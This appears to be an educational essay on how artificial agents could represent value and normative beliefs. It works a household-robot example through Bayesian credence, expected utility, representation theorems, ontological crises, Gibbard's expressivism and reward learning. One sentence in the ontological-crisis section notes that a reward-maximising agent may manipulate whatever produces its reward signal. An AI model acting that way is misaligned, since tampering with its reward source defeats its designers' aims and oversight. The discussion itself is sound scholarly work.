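# Representing normative and evaluative beliefs in artificial agents

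## Belief, credence and value judgement in a model of an agent

An evaluative belief is a belief-like state whose content is that something is good, bad, better or worse. A normative belief is one whose content is that someone ought to, ought not to or may do something. People doubt such beliefs, argue over them and occasionally give them up, much as they do with beliefs about facts. The standard models of an artificial agent, however, have one component that describes the world and a separate one that scores outcomes, and a judgement such as "it is wrong to wake him" seems to belong partly to each. The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and whether they can be true.

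The running example is a household robot that holds a message for its sleeping owner. The robot can wake him and deliver the message now, or wait until morning. Its credence that the message is urgent is 0.3. Delivering the message now has a value of 10 if it is urgent and 0 if it is not, and waking the owner subtracts 4 in either case. Waiting has a value of 0.

### Credence and conditionalisation

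A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a probability between 0 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms for credences. Probabilism requires that the credences in a full set of exclusive possibilities are never negative and sum to 1, so a robot with credence 0.3 in "urgent" has 0.7 in "not urgent". Conditionalisation governs learning. After the agent learns E, its new credence in a hypothesis H is its old credence in H given E:

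new Cr(H) = Cr(H given E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E)

In practice this means dropping every possibility that conflicts with E to zero and scaling up what remains until it sums to 1 again.

Suppose the robot's credence that the sender will ring a second time within five minutes is 0.8 if the message is urgent and 0.2 if it is not. Before the second call, the robot divides its credence among four possibilities: urgent with a second call (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), urgent without one (0.06), not urgent with a second call (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14), and not urgent without one (0.56). When the second call comes, the two possibilities without one drop to zero, leaving 0.24 and 0.14, which sum to 0.38. Dividing each by 0.38 gives 0.63 and 0.37, so the robot's credence that the message is urgent rises from 0.3 to 0.63.

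These norms do not determine the robot's initial credence. If it had started at 0.05, the same call would have raised it only to about 0.17. Bayesians disagree about how far reason restricts initial credences. Some allow any coherent set, while others also require freedom from bias. On all these views, an agent that starts with zero credence in a claim can never learn it by conditionalisation, whatever the evidence, because scaling up zero gives zero. This applies to claims about value as much as to claims about phone calls.

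### Utility and expected utility

To decide what to do, the robot needs a utility function as well as credences. The function gives each outcome a number for how strongly the robot prefers it. According to *Values*, an undated reference article on the theory of agents, this is the canonical way to represent what an agent is trying to achieve, but it is an idealisation, because most things that people might call agents contain nothing so well defined.

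The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, if A) × U(o)

Waking the owner has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, and waiting has an expected utility of 0, so the robot waits. After the second call, the expected utility of waking him rises to 0.63 × 10 − 4, or about 2.3, so the robot wakes him. The break-even credence is 0.4.

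Those numbers must do more than rank the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. She assigns utilities of 5 to being dry but burdened with an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If the utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. The advice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes the advice, so the robot's 4 means nothing by itself. Together with the 10, it determines that the robot will disturb the owner's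 sleep once the chance of urgency exceeds 0.4.

Contemporary decision theorists typically take utilities to measure preference. On that reading, "waking him: −4" summarises how the robot is disposed to choose, and cannot be right or wrong. The philosopher John Broome takes utilities to measure which outcomes are objectively better and by how much. On his reading, the same entry in the robot's table would describe how good that outcome is relative to others, and could be mistaken. Because the arithmetic is the same on both readings, nobody can tell from the formula alone whether the robot has a value judgement or merely a preference.

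### Direction of fit

Philosophers often explain the difference between belief and desire by direction of fit. A belief should match the world, and when the two disagree, the belief is wrong. An agent with a desire instead tries to change the world to match it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote the best-known illustration, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases do not match his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if they do not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

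The robot's numbers seem to fit this distinction neatly. The 0.3 is like an entry in the detective's record, since it changed to 0.63 when the phone rang. The −4 is like an item on the shopping list, since it guides what the robot does and no sound or image changes it.

Turning the picture into a definition is harder. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief that p tends to disappear when the believer has a perception with the content that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to survive and to dispose its owner to bring p about. Sobel and Copp object that perceptions have this effect only on people who trust them. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. She would stop if she took the perception to be accurate, but taking it to be accurate is already a belief, so adding this condition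 would define belief in terms of belief. Sobel and Copp also challenge the claim about desires, with the example of a fan who truly wants a team to win but loses that desire as the team starts losing.

Conditionalisation has a similar gap. The rule applies only once the agent has learned E, so some other part of the robot must first classify the noise as a second call. Still, an engineer can inspect the robot to see which quantities change in response to which inputs, so the contrast remains useful for sorting the robot's parts even if it fails as an account of what belief is.

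### Why a value judgement fits neither side

Smith (2004), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, calls evaluative judgement "Janus-faced" because it resembles both belief and desire. A person can be more or less confident in the judgement "waking him is bad", and more or less justified in making it, as with a belief. She can also reason her way to it ("he is ill, and it is bad to wake the ill"). Yet the judgement also seems able to lead a rational person to act, as a desire does, without any extra desire to do whatever she happens to value.

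The belief-like side of a value judgement has more structure than the robot's table can record, because the table has room for only one number. Smith, as summarised by Lenman (2003) in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, finds three ways in which value judgements vary: certitude, or how confident the person is; robustness, or how well that confidence holds up against new information; and importance, or how much value or disvalue is at stake. Imagine two robots that agree on every fact about sleep. One is certain that waking a person is a minor harm, worth 4. The other is divided, with credence 0.5 that it is a serious wrong, worth 8, and 0.5 that it does not matter at all. If the divided robot averages these values, its expected disvalue is also 4, so both robots record −4 and behave identically tonight. They would behave differently only if the divided robot became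 convinced of one view. It would let the owner sleep even after the second call if it were convinced that waking him is a serious wrong (6.3 − 8 is below zero), and would have woken him at the start if it were convinced that waking him does not matter.

Cognitivism is the view that value judgements are beliefs and so can be true or false. A cognitivist need not think that any of them are true. Error theorists, for example, accept that moral statements express beliefs but think they are all false. Non-cognitivism is the view that value judgements are not beliefs, and most versions identify them with something closer to desire, approval or planning. On the simplest version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, calling an act wrong is rather like booing it.

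Smith thinks that the structure just described favours cognitivism, because desires vary only in strength, relative to each other and over time, which is not enough to account separately for certitude, robustness and importance. Lenman replies that a non-cognitivist can find the structure elsewhere. On the account he offers, to value something is to desire it because one thinks that a better-informed and cleverer version of oneself would desire it. Certitude is then one's confidence about what that improved self would want, and importance is how strongly the improved self would want it. Lenman claims only that this account meets the challenge, not that it is true, and it does seem to meet it. But the doubt now attaches to an ordinary belief about a hypothetical person, and the rest of the value judgement is a desire to follow that person's lead. Being open to doubt is therefore weak evidence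 that a judgement is wholly a belief.

Moral judgements also seem to differ from other beliefs in how they should respond to testimony. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) imagines someone saying that a one per cent rise in sales tax would raise a certain sum. If her credentials are good, one should believe her. But if someone says that the rise would be morally wrong, many people would ask for her reasons rather than her credentials. Some philosophers dispute this contrast, arguing that people should trust a reliable speaker on moral questions too. Hills accepts the contrast without giving up cognitivism. She suggests that moral judgements may be beliefs in a broad sense, states that represent the world, without being the kind of belief that should respond to bare testimony.

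The desire-like side causes more trouble. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) states Smith's "moral problem" as three claims: moral judgements express beliefs about moral facts, moral judgements motivate, and motivation requires a desire, which is a different kind of state from a belief. Each claim is plausible, but together they conflict. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still regards this as the central problem of metaethics, thirty years after first posing it. For the robot, the problem is how to connect judgement to action. If "waking him is bad" is a credence, and credences affect the robot's actions only through utilities, then the judgement alone does not affect what the robot does.

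### Judging, reporting and being moved

To find where a robot represents value judgements, we first need to settle what would count as a belief in a machine. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) take a belief to be roughly an attitude of taking a proposition to be true. They identify it by its role in the agent's reasoning and action, which tend to make sense if the proposition is true. They count credences as beliefs. They also suspect that readers who doubt that machines have real beliefs could substitute "belief-like states" with little loss.

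Ma and Valton also separate norms about what one ought to do, may do or ought not to do from norms about what is good or bad. Normative and evaluative beliefs differ in the same way, so an agent can believe that an act is bad in some respect and still believe that it ought to do it. If the house is on fire, waking the owner is bad to the extent that it is unpleasant for him, but the robot ought to wake him.

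The distinction between an agent's first-order value judgements and its beliefs about what people value matters even more for machines. A first-order value judgement is the agent's own judgement that something is good or required. A belief about what people value is a factual belief that some person or group holds such a judgement. A robot may be nearly certain that its owner thinks it bad to wake him, because it has heard him say so, yet have no view of its own on whether it is bad. His saying so is excellent evidence of what he thinks, but it is much less clear whether it is evidence that he is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes subjectivists who hold that for an act to be right just is for some person or group to approve of it. If the robot's designers adopted that theory, with the owner as the person whose approval counts, the two beliefs would be the same. Without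 that theory, the robot could coherently believe that its owner thinks waking him is bad and that it isn't.

Being moved not to do something is also different from judging that one shouldn't do it. If an engineer fitted the robot with a latch that kept it out of the bedroom at night, it would never wake anyone, but it would not be judging anything. Whether an agent can make a genuine judgement without any motivation is disputed. According to *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution*, internalists hold that anyone who makes a genuine normative judgement is necessarily motivated to act on it, and externalists deny this.

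So where in the robot is "waking him is bad"? There are several candidates, and different things would change them.

| State in the robot | Content | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | The message is urgent | A second call, the sender's name |
| Belief about what people value | The owner thinks waking him is bad | What he says and does when woken |
| Evaluative belief | Waking him is bad | Reasons and arguments; observation only on some views |
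| Normative belief | The robot ought not to wake him tonight | Reasons and arguments, or a change in what is at stake |
| Utility entry | No proposition, only the number −4 | An engineer's edit, or further training |

As first described, the robot has only the top and bottom rows. Its aversion to waking the owner is represented by the −4, which affects its choices, but the robot cannot doubt that number, infer it from anything or use it as a premise. Adding the sentence "waking him is bad" to its beliefs, with a credence of 0.9, would give it a value judgement it could treat in these ways. The robot would still behave exactly as before until somebody connected the sentence to its choices.

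The main proposals differ over how much to move out of that fixed number. The most conservative keeps value in the utility function, or in the agent's plans, and reserves credence for facts. Some work in machine learning treats the reward function as uncertain, so that the robot infers what it should pursue from human behaviour, although what it infers looks at first sight like a belief about what people value. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty spread credence over whole moral theories. Logicians write norms and evaluations as statements with their own rules of inference. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the propositions that carry credences also carry desirabilities, which suggests that "waking him is bad" might be another such proposition. Any proposal that treats the judgement as a belief needs an account of how it affects what the robot does and what could count as evidence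 for it, since sensor readings of what is the case do not establish what ought to be.

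## Value kept apart from belief: utility functions and plans

Many philosophers would leave the robot's table as it is. On the Humean view, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, beliefs are only about facts, and valuing something is a different kind of state that no fact can show to be false. If so, an engineer is right to keep "waking him is bad" out of the robot's beliefs.

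The Humean view is stronger than it may look, because it allows wants to respond to evidence. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, describes a version based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that common-sense psychology is roughly Bayesian decision theory, and who also produced a theorem against treating desires as beliefs about what is good. The agent has credences over possible worlds and a set of intrinsic values, which are the part of its wants that does not depend on its beliefs. A function V gives each complete world a number (Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, rejects this assumption). How strongly the agent wants a proposition p to be true is the average value of the worlds where p is true, weighted by its credences given p:

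desire for p = Σ Cr(w given p) × V(w), summed over the worlds w in which p is true

In the robot's case, a world where it wakes the owner with an urgent message has a value of 10 − 4 = 6, and a world where it wakes him for nothing has a value of −4. If the robot's decision is no evidence of whether the message is urgent, its desire to wake him is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−4) = −1. This is the same as the earlier expected utility, 0.3 × 10 − 4, so the robot lets him sleep. After the second call the figure again rises to about 2.3. The robot now wants to wake him, although the values of the two worlds are still 6 and −4.

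A Humean can say the same about much of what people call changing their minds about value. Someone who decides that a food is bad after learning that it causes illness has changed her belief about the food, but she disliked illness all along. The Humean also doesn't need to explain what a fact about value would be, or how a robot's sensors could detect one.

### What the representation theorems prove

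A designer can simply type in the 10 and the −4, but it is less obvious what such numbers measure. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from preferences. Their theorem is about an agent that ranks lotteries, which are options that produce various outcomes with known probabilities. The ranking must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
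- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when the same chance of some third lottery dilutes both.

If the ranking meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

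An observer could use this result to measure the robot's utilities. Three outcomes matter tonight. The observer assigns 1 to the best, "woken for an urgent message", and 0 to the worst, "woken for nothing". To find the utility of the middle one, "left asleep", she offers the robot a choice between leaving the owner asleep for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and raises the chance of the best outcome until the robot is indifferent. That happens at 0.4, because 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0, so "left asleep" gets a utility of 0.4. On this scale, waking the owner tonight has an expected utility of 0.3 and waiting has 0.4, so the robot still waits.

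Adding 4 to the designer's numbers and dividing by 10 gives the observer's numbers, none of which is negative. Such changes never affect what the robot chooses, so both sets fit its preferences perfectly. The preferences therefore fix the utility function only up to its scale and zero point. The function can represent that waking him for nothing is worse than leaving him asleep, but not that waking him for nothing is bad, because the preferences don't determine the point below which an outcome is bad.

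Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived them along with the utilities. In his framework, an agent ranks acts, each of which leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world. Meacham and Weisberg explain in *Rejecting Representationalism* that if the rankings meet Savage's conditions, exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility function that is again unique up to scale and zero point. So it seems that anyone who knew enough about an agent's choices could work out both what it believes and what it values.

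### Stored and ascribed utility functions

The representation theorems show only that we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can also represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then takes on Moriarty's beliefs and utilities but keeps his old preferences. Savage's theorem would assign him the same probability and utility functions as before, although they would no longer describe his mind.

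The same is true of machines. One robot might store the 10 and the −4 and do the multiplication. Another might have only the rule "wake him if the credence in urgency is above 0.4". A third might have no credences and wake him whenever the phone rings twice. All three behave identically on a night like this one, so an observer could ascribe the same utility function to each. But if the designer wanted to give more weight to the owner's sleep, she could change the −4 to −7 in the first robot, which would then let him sleep through the second call. The other two store no separate value for his sleep that she could change.

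Even if a robot stores credences and values, its choices may not reveal which credences and values it has. Suppose a robot has credence 0.6 that the message is urgent, values waking the owner for an urgent message at 3, and values waking him for nothing at −7. Its expected utility for waking him is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−7) = −1, as before. After the second call, both this robot and the original one prefer to wake him. They will agree on whether to wake him after any evidence, provided they agree on how likely that evidence is if the message is urgent and if it is not. Yet the original robot thinks the message is probably not urgent, while this one thinks it probably is but cares less about delivering it.

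An observer could tell these two robots apart by offering them bets on whether the message is urgent, but only if she assumed that the prize was worth the same to them either way. Savage's theorem includes this kind of assumption. Elliott concludes that choices leave beliefs and desires radically underdetermined, and that the representation theorems give no good reason to think otherwise. Lewis's solution was to restrict which combinations of belief and desire count as possible for an agent. This requires a theory of what agents are like, which does not come from the choices.

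Ascribing utilities from behaviour also makes it hard to describe an agent that acts against its own judgement. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey suggested that a dieter who gives in to a treat prefers having it, but also prefers not to have that preference. Meacham and Weisberg object that this approach puts every passing impulse that is strong enough to cause action into the utility function, which then no longer captures what the dieter values. Similarly, if a faulty wheel sent the robot into the bedroom at three in the morning, an observer who counted everything the robot did as a choice would have to ascribe a higher utility to waking the owner. We can say that the robot did something it valued avoiding only if it has a stored utility function, or some other state that the engineer can identify separately from the movement.

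### What such an agent cannot learn

Suppose the robot does store its table. It can still learn a great deal about the message. If it could find out for certain whether the message was urgent, it would wake the owner in the 30 per cent of cases where it was, and let him sleep otherwise. The expected utility of that plan is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, compared with 0 for waiting, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 1.8 units of utility for the answer. But it should give up nothing to find out whether waking him is really as bad as 4, because its calculations don't treat that as an open question.

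The problem becomes practical if the designer meant to type 40. The robot could read her notes, become certain that she had made a typing error, and keep using the 4. Its belief about what she meant would be true but would not affect any choice it makes using the table. A strict Humean might reply that the robot has made no mistake about value, since there is nothing for it to be mistaken about, and that the error is entirely the designer's. That may be right, but it does not help the owner, which is one reason some researchers make the waking cost itself uncertain.

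The Humean can reduce the problem by having the table assign numbers to more fundamental things. If the −4 stood for expected tiredness and annoyance, the robot could learn that its owner had been ill and would suffer more than usual, and so become less willing to wake him. But the new table would need numbers for tiredness and annoyance, and the robot could not question those either.

### When the world-model changes

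A utility function can also lose its meaning, because it refers to things in the agent's world-model and a capable agent will sometimes replace that model with a better one. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of its environment. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent moves from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not treat atoms as clearly defined objects, or may not mention them at all. The agent then still has a goal but cannot tell which states achieve it. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* compares this to a believer losing faith in God and finding that goals based on that faith no longer make sense.

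The agent could avoid the problem if its utility function were about its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what the agent does to the world. The signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces it.

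He proposes translating the old utility function instead. Let U be the function over the states of the old model. The agent needs a map, φ, that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

new U(s) = Σ φ(t given s) × U(t), summed over the old states t

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so that square has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. It seems obvious that the right end should still have a utility of 1, which makes this a good test for a method that can't use the names of the squares.

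The method chooses φ by comparing how the two models behave. It also looks for a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also agree. De Blanc measures each discrepancy by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. His program starts from random maps and adjusts them to reduce the total. The table below gives the best φ from ten runs and, for comparison, what the same map would do if the agent had wanted to stand on the third square of the old corridor.

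| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent correctly ends up wanting to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, but the match between the models is rough in the middle. If the agent moves right from new square 3, it will certainly reach square 4. The detour through the old model gives that result a probability of only 0.36 and gives the right end a probability of almost 0.5. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is fair for the old squares, which return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but the probability for the new middle square is only 0.28.

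The more serious difficulty is that the method matches states by how they behave, which may have little to do with why anyone valued them. Suppose the household robot's old model recognises only "asleep" and "awake", and its new model adds "drowsy". If φ maps "drowsy" half to each, disturbing a drowsy owner will carry a penalty of 2, compared with 4 for a sleeping one. That figure might be sensible, but the method derives it by comparing sensor readings and responses to the robot's actions, even though how bad it is to disturb a drowsy person is a question about value.

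De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models, and too computationally demanding for large ones. As an alternative, he suggests that the designer give utilities for some states of a single model and the agent generalise to the rest. To do that well, the agent would need some idea of why the designer valued those states, which a list of utilities does not provide.

### Gibbard's worlds and norms

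Expressivists also keep value apart from factual belief, but they give the value side much more structure than a table of numbers. On their view, someone who says that an act is wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or a plan, rather than describing a fact. They must then explain why people argue about these attitudes, draw conclusions from them and call them true, as they do with beliefs. Expressivists who attempt this are often called quasi-realists. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, quotes several of them, including Allan Gibbard, who writes "I genuinely believe that pain is bad" and offers his theory as an account of what it is to believe such things.

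Inference is the hardest thing to explain. Someone can accept the claim "if waking him is wrong, then ringing a bell outside his door is wrong" without disapproving of either act. If she also accepts that waking him is wrong, she is committed to concluding that ringing the bell is wrong. But if "wrong" only expresses disapproval, it is hard to see what the word means after "if", where nobody is disapproving of anything. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem.

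Gibbard's 1990 solution extends a standard way of modelling factual beliefs, in which a belief rules out possible worlds. Believing that the message is urgent, for example, means ruling out every world in which it isn't. Gibbard pairs each possible world w with a complete system of norms n, which settles which acts are forbidden, optional or required in every situation. "Waking him is wrong" holds at the pair (w, n) if n forbids waking him given the facts in w. Making this judgement means ruling out every pair at which it doesn't hold.

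A small version of the model has two possible worlds, one where the message is urgent and one where it is not, and three norms about waking the owner. "Never" forbids waking him, "urgent only" forbids it unless the message is urgent, and "anytime" always allows it. Combining each world with each norm gives six pairs. Suppose the robot accepts the premises "if the message is not urgent, waking him is wrong" and "the message is not urgent".

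| World | Norm | Is waking him wrong? | Premise that rules the pair out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Never | Yes | The message is not urgent |
| Urgent | Urgent only | No | The message is not urgent |
| Urgent | Anytime | No | The message is not urgent |
| Not urgent | Never | Yes | None |
| Not urgent | Urgent only | Yes | None |
| Not urgent | Anytime | No | If it is not urgent, waking him is wrong |

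Waking him is wrong at both remaining pairs, so the conclusion follows. If the robot accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion, it would rule out every pair and have no consistent view left. The table also shows that the conditional by itself rules out only the combination of a non-urgent message with the norm "anytime". Accepting the conditional alone does not settle whether the message is urgent or commit the robot to disapproving of anything it might do tonight.

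In 2003 Gibbard replaced the norms with complete plans for what to do in every possible situation. This version is attractive to anyone designing an agent because it ties judgement to action. Adding the sentence "waking him is bad" to the robot's beliefs did not change its behaviour until somebody connected the sentence to its choices. If the robot's judgement that it ought to let him sleep is a plan to let him sleep, nobody has to add that connection.

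The table shows which sets of judgements are consistent, but it assumes that ruling out a plan conflicts with adopting it in the same way that disbelieving something conflicts with believing it. Gibbard appeals to the idea that people can disagree in their plans as well as about the facts. Whether this explains the conflict or just redescribes it is still in dispute. The model also doesn't remove the problem of a changing world-model. A norm about sleeping people still has to be translated when the robot acquires a new account of what sleep is.

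### Smith's objection from certitude

In Gibbard's model, an agent either rules out a pair or does not. But people hold moral views with more or less confidence, so the obvious extension is to give each pair a weight. Suppose the robot gives 0.2 to "never", 0.7 to "urgent only" and 0.1 to "anytime", whatever the facts, and has credence 0.3 that the message is urgent. The total weight on "waking him is wrong" is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. After the second call it falls to about 0.46, because the message is now more likely to be urgent.

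The arithmetic is easy, but interpreting the 0.7 is much harder. The 0.3 is an ordinary credence. If accepting a norm is having a plan, the 0.7 would have to be the degree to which the robot has that plan. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, doubt that plans of the relevant kind come in degrees.

This is a version of Smith's objection that desires have too little structure to account separately for certitude, importance and robustness. If the stability of a desire accounts for robustness, its strength has to account for both certitude and importance. MacAskill and colleagues give examples where these two differ. A person may have little confidence that an autonomous life has great value in itself, and a lot of confidence that bodily pleasure has moderate value. If the strength of her desire represents certitude, nothing represents importance, and vice versa.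 Stability can't represent certitude either, because someone can be completely sure of each opinion she takes from a newspaper and hold a different one the next day.

Smith considers whether a non-cognitivist could use second-order desires to distinguish importance from certitude. Importance would be how strongly Mary desires to keep her promises, and certitude would be how strongly she desires to have that desire. He thinks this assignment is arbitrary because it could just as well be reversed. MacAskill and colleagues add that certainty has a maximum, while desire does not. They also imagine a demon who will hurt Mary's family unless she desires to keep her promises. She would then very strongly desire to have that desire, but would be no more certain that she had a reason to keep her promises.

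Lenman treated certitude as confidence about what an improved version of oneself would want. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, gave a similar account that allows people to have quite different ideas of a good adviser. He mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect who, on one philosopher's reading, thought knowledge so harmful that they would have seen their own fully informed selves as Satan-like. On Ridge's account, to call an act desirable is to favour whatever a certain kind of adviser would recommend and to believe that such an adviser would recommend this act, with certitude being the strength of that belief.

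This belief, however, is about a matter of fact. As MacAskill and colleagues object, someone can be certain what a fully informed adviser would approve of and still wonder whether the adviser would be right. Lenman allows for some doubt of this kind by letting a person be unsure whether her improved self would want her to follow its advice, but that is still doubt about what the improved self would want. Ridge accepted that his account did not cover confidence in one's conception of the good itself, but considered this gap narrow and rather philosophical. For an artificial agent, the gap seems wide, because a designer who worries that she has given the robot the wrong standard wants it to be able to doubt the standard itself, not just how it applies.

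In 2007 Ridge tried to fill the gap by making certitude depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow the adviser, relative to her other desires. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson showed that this had strange consequences. When a person falls in love, her strong new desires make her desire to follow the adviser relatively weaker, so the account implies that she becomes less confident in all her moral judgements at once. Ridge now acknowledges that such problems led him to abandon the account.

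Other philosophers have compared moral doubt to being in two minds. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* discusses a feature of attitudes that Smith may have overlooked, Spinoza's vacillation, in which a person loves and hates the same thing. John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder compare some moral doubt to hesitation over a borderline case of a vague word. Ridge objects that someone who hesitates over whether to call a man bald does not think there is a further fact to discover, whereas people agonise over whether they must tell a friend's spouse about the friend's affair. Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, also reject the borderline-case account, arguing that it faces the same problem as its predecessors.

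### Betting on a norm

Ridge's more recent reply drops the search for extra structure in desire. He notes that philosophers commonly explain ordinary credences through betting, broadly understood as a willingness to risk something one cares about on a proposition being true. A credence in this sense belongs to the agent's whole pattern of choices rather than to any single belief. Ridge argues that expressivists can therefore give the same account of moral credences as everyone else.

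An agent can bet on a moral claim only if she thinks something she cares about depends on it. Suppose a woman believes that if lying is wrong, she will be punished in the afterlife for each lie. If she is only just willing to tell a lie that gains her 1 unit but risks a punishment that would take away 4, her credence that lying is wrong is 0.25. She need not believe in an afterlife, because the account is based on what she would choose if she had a belief of this kind. Ridge suggests that an atheist's stake could instead be a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

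The general desire to do what is best also explains how certitude affects action. Ridge describes Jones, who must choose between a pleasure and an achievement. Jones thinks that if both are good, they are equally good, but his credence that the pleasure is good at all is 0.9, and his credence that the achievement is good at all is only 0.7. His two judgements motivate him equally because they assign equal importance. His further desire to do what is best tips him towards the pleasure, because he is more confident that it is good.

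Smith has argued that there is something fetishistic about wanting to do the right thing as such, rather than wanting the particular things that are right. Ridge replies that the more direct motives come first, and that the general desire is needed when goods conflict and the agent is surer of some than of others. But needing this desire removes part of the expressivist model's appeal, which was that a judgement would guide action by itself. If Ridge is right about Jones, a robot with weighted plans would also need a general aim of doing what is best, which its designer would have to build in separately.

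The betting account has technical problems too. An agent's willingness to bet on one proposition depends on her confidence in others, such as whether the bet will pay out, so explaining credence by betting looks circular. Offering a bet can also change the credence it is meant to measure. Ridge's example is that he has a very low credence that he will bang his head on the wall in the next minute, but it would rise if he thought someone would pay him to do it. He replies that these are problems for any betting account, including a cognitivist's. But Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson argue in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020) that his version faces severe difficulties that do not arise if moral judgements are beliefs.

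Ridge's argument also explicitly depends on expressivists being able to solve the Frege–Geach problem, since an agent cannot take a bet on whether lying is wrong without understanding "if lying is wrong". Sepielli (2012) goes further in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, claiming that any non-cognitivist theory with a chance of solving that problem can also answer Smith. If he is right, certitude is not a separate obstacle for expressivists, and the question is whether Gibbard's model, or something like it, explains inference.

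Expressivists may face a different difficulty if they succeed. Lillehammer and Moller (2025), in *We can believe quasi-realism*, describe an influential dilemma on which quasi-realists either cannot say everything realists want to say about morality, or can say all of it and so become realists. The second possibility is less of a worry for a designer, who could use the same data structure for an expressivist's plans and a cognitivist's beliefs if the plans carry weights, support inferences and change under argument as the beliefs do.

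## Credence over reward functions and shared norms

A designer who is unsure whether the penalty for waking the owner is 4 can give the robot credences over several numbers. The penalty is then an unknown quantity, like the urgency of the message, and the robot can learn about both by conditionalisation.

Suppose the robot has credence 0.5 that the penalty for waking the owner is 4 and credence 0.5 that it is 1. The expected penalty is 2.5. The robot's credence that the message is urgent is still 0.3, so waking him has an expected value of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, compared with 0 for waiting, and the robot wakes him. It let him sleep when it had the same credence about the message but was certain that the penalty was 4.

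### Learning rewards from behaviour

Most work of this kind comes from machine learning, where a reward function scores states or actions and the agent tries to maximise its total reward. Researchers write the unknown part of the function as θ, the reward parameters. In the robot's case, θ is just the cost of waking the owner. After watching what he does, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

P(θ given behaviour) ∝ P(θ) × P(behaviour given θ)

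The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot multiplies the two terms for each value of θ and rescales the results as before. The prior, P(θ), comes from the designer. The other term requires a model of how people choose, because the robot has to know how likely someone with a given reward function would be to do what it saw. The usual model makes better actions exponentially more likely:

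P(action given θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the action that is best by his own standards. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and if β is large, he almost always picks the best action. Roboticists call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational.

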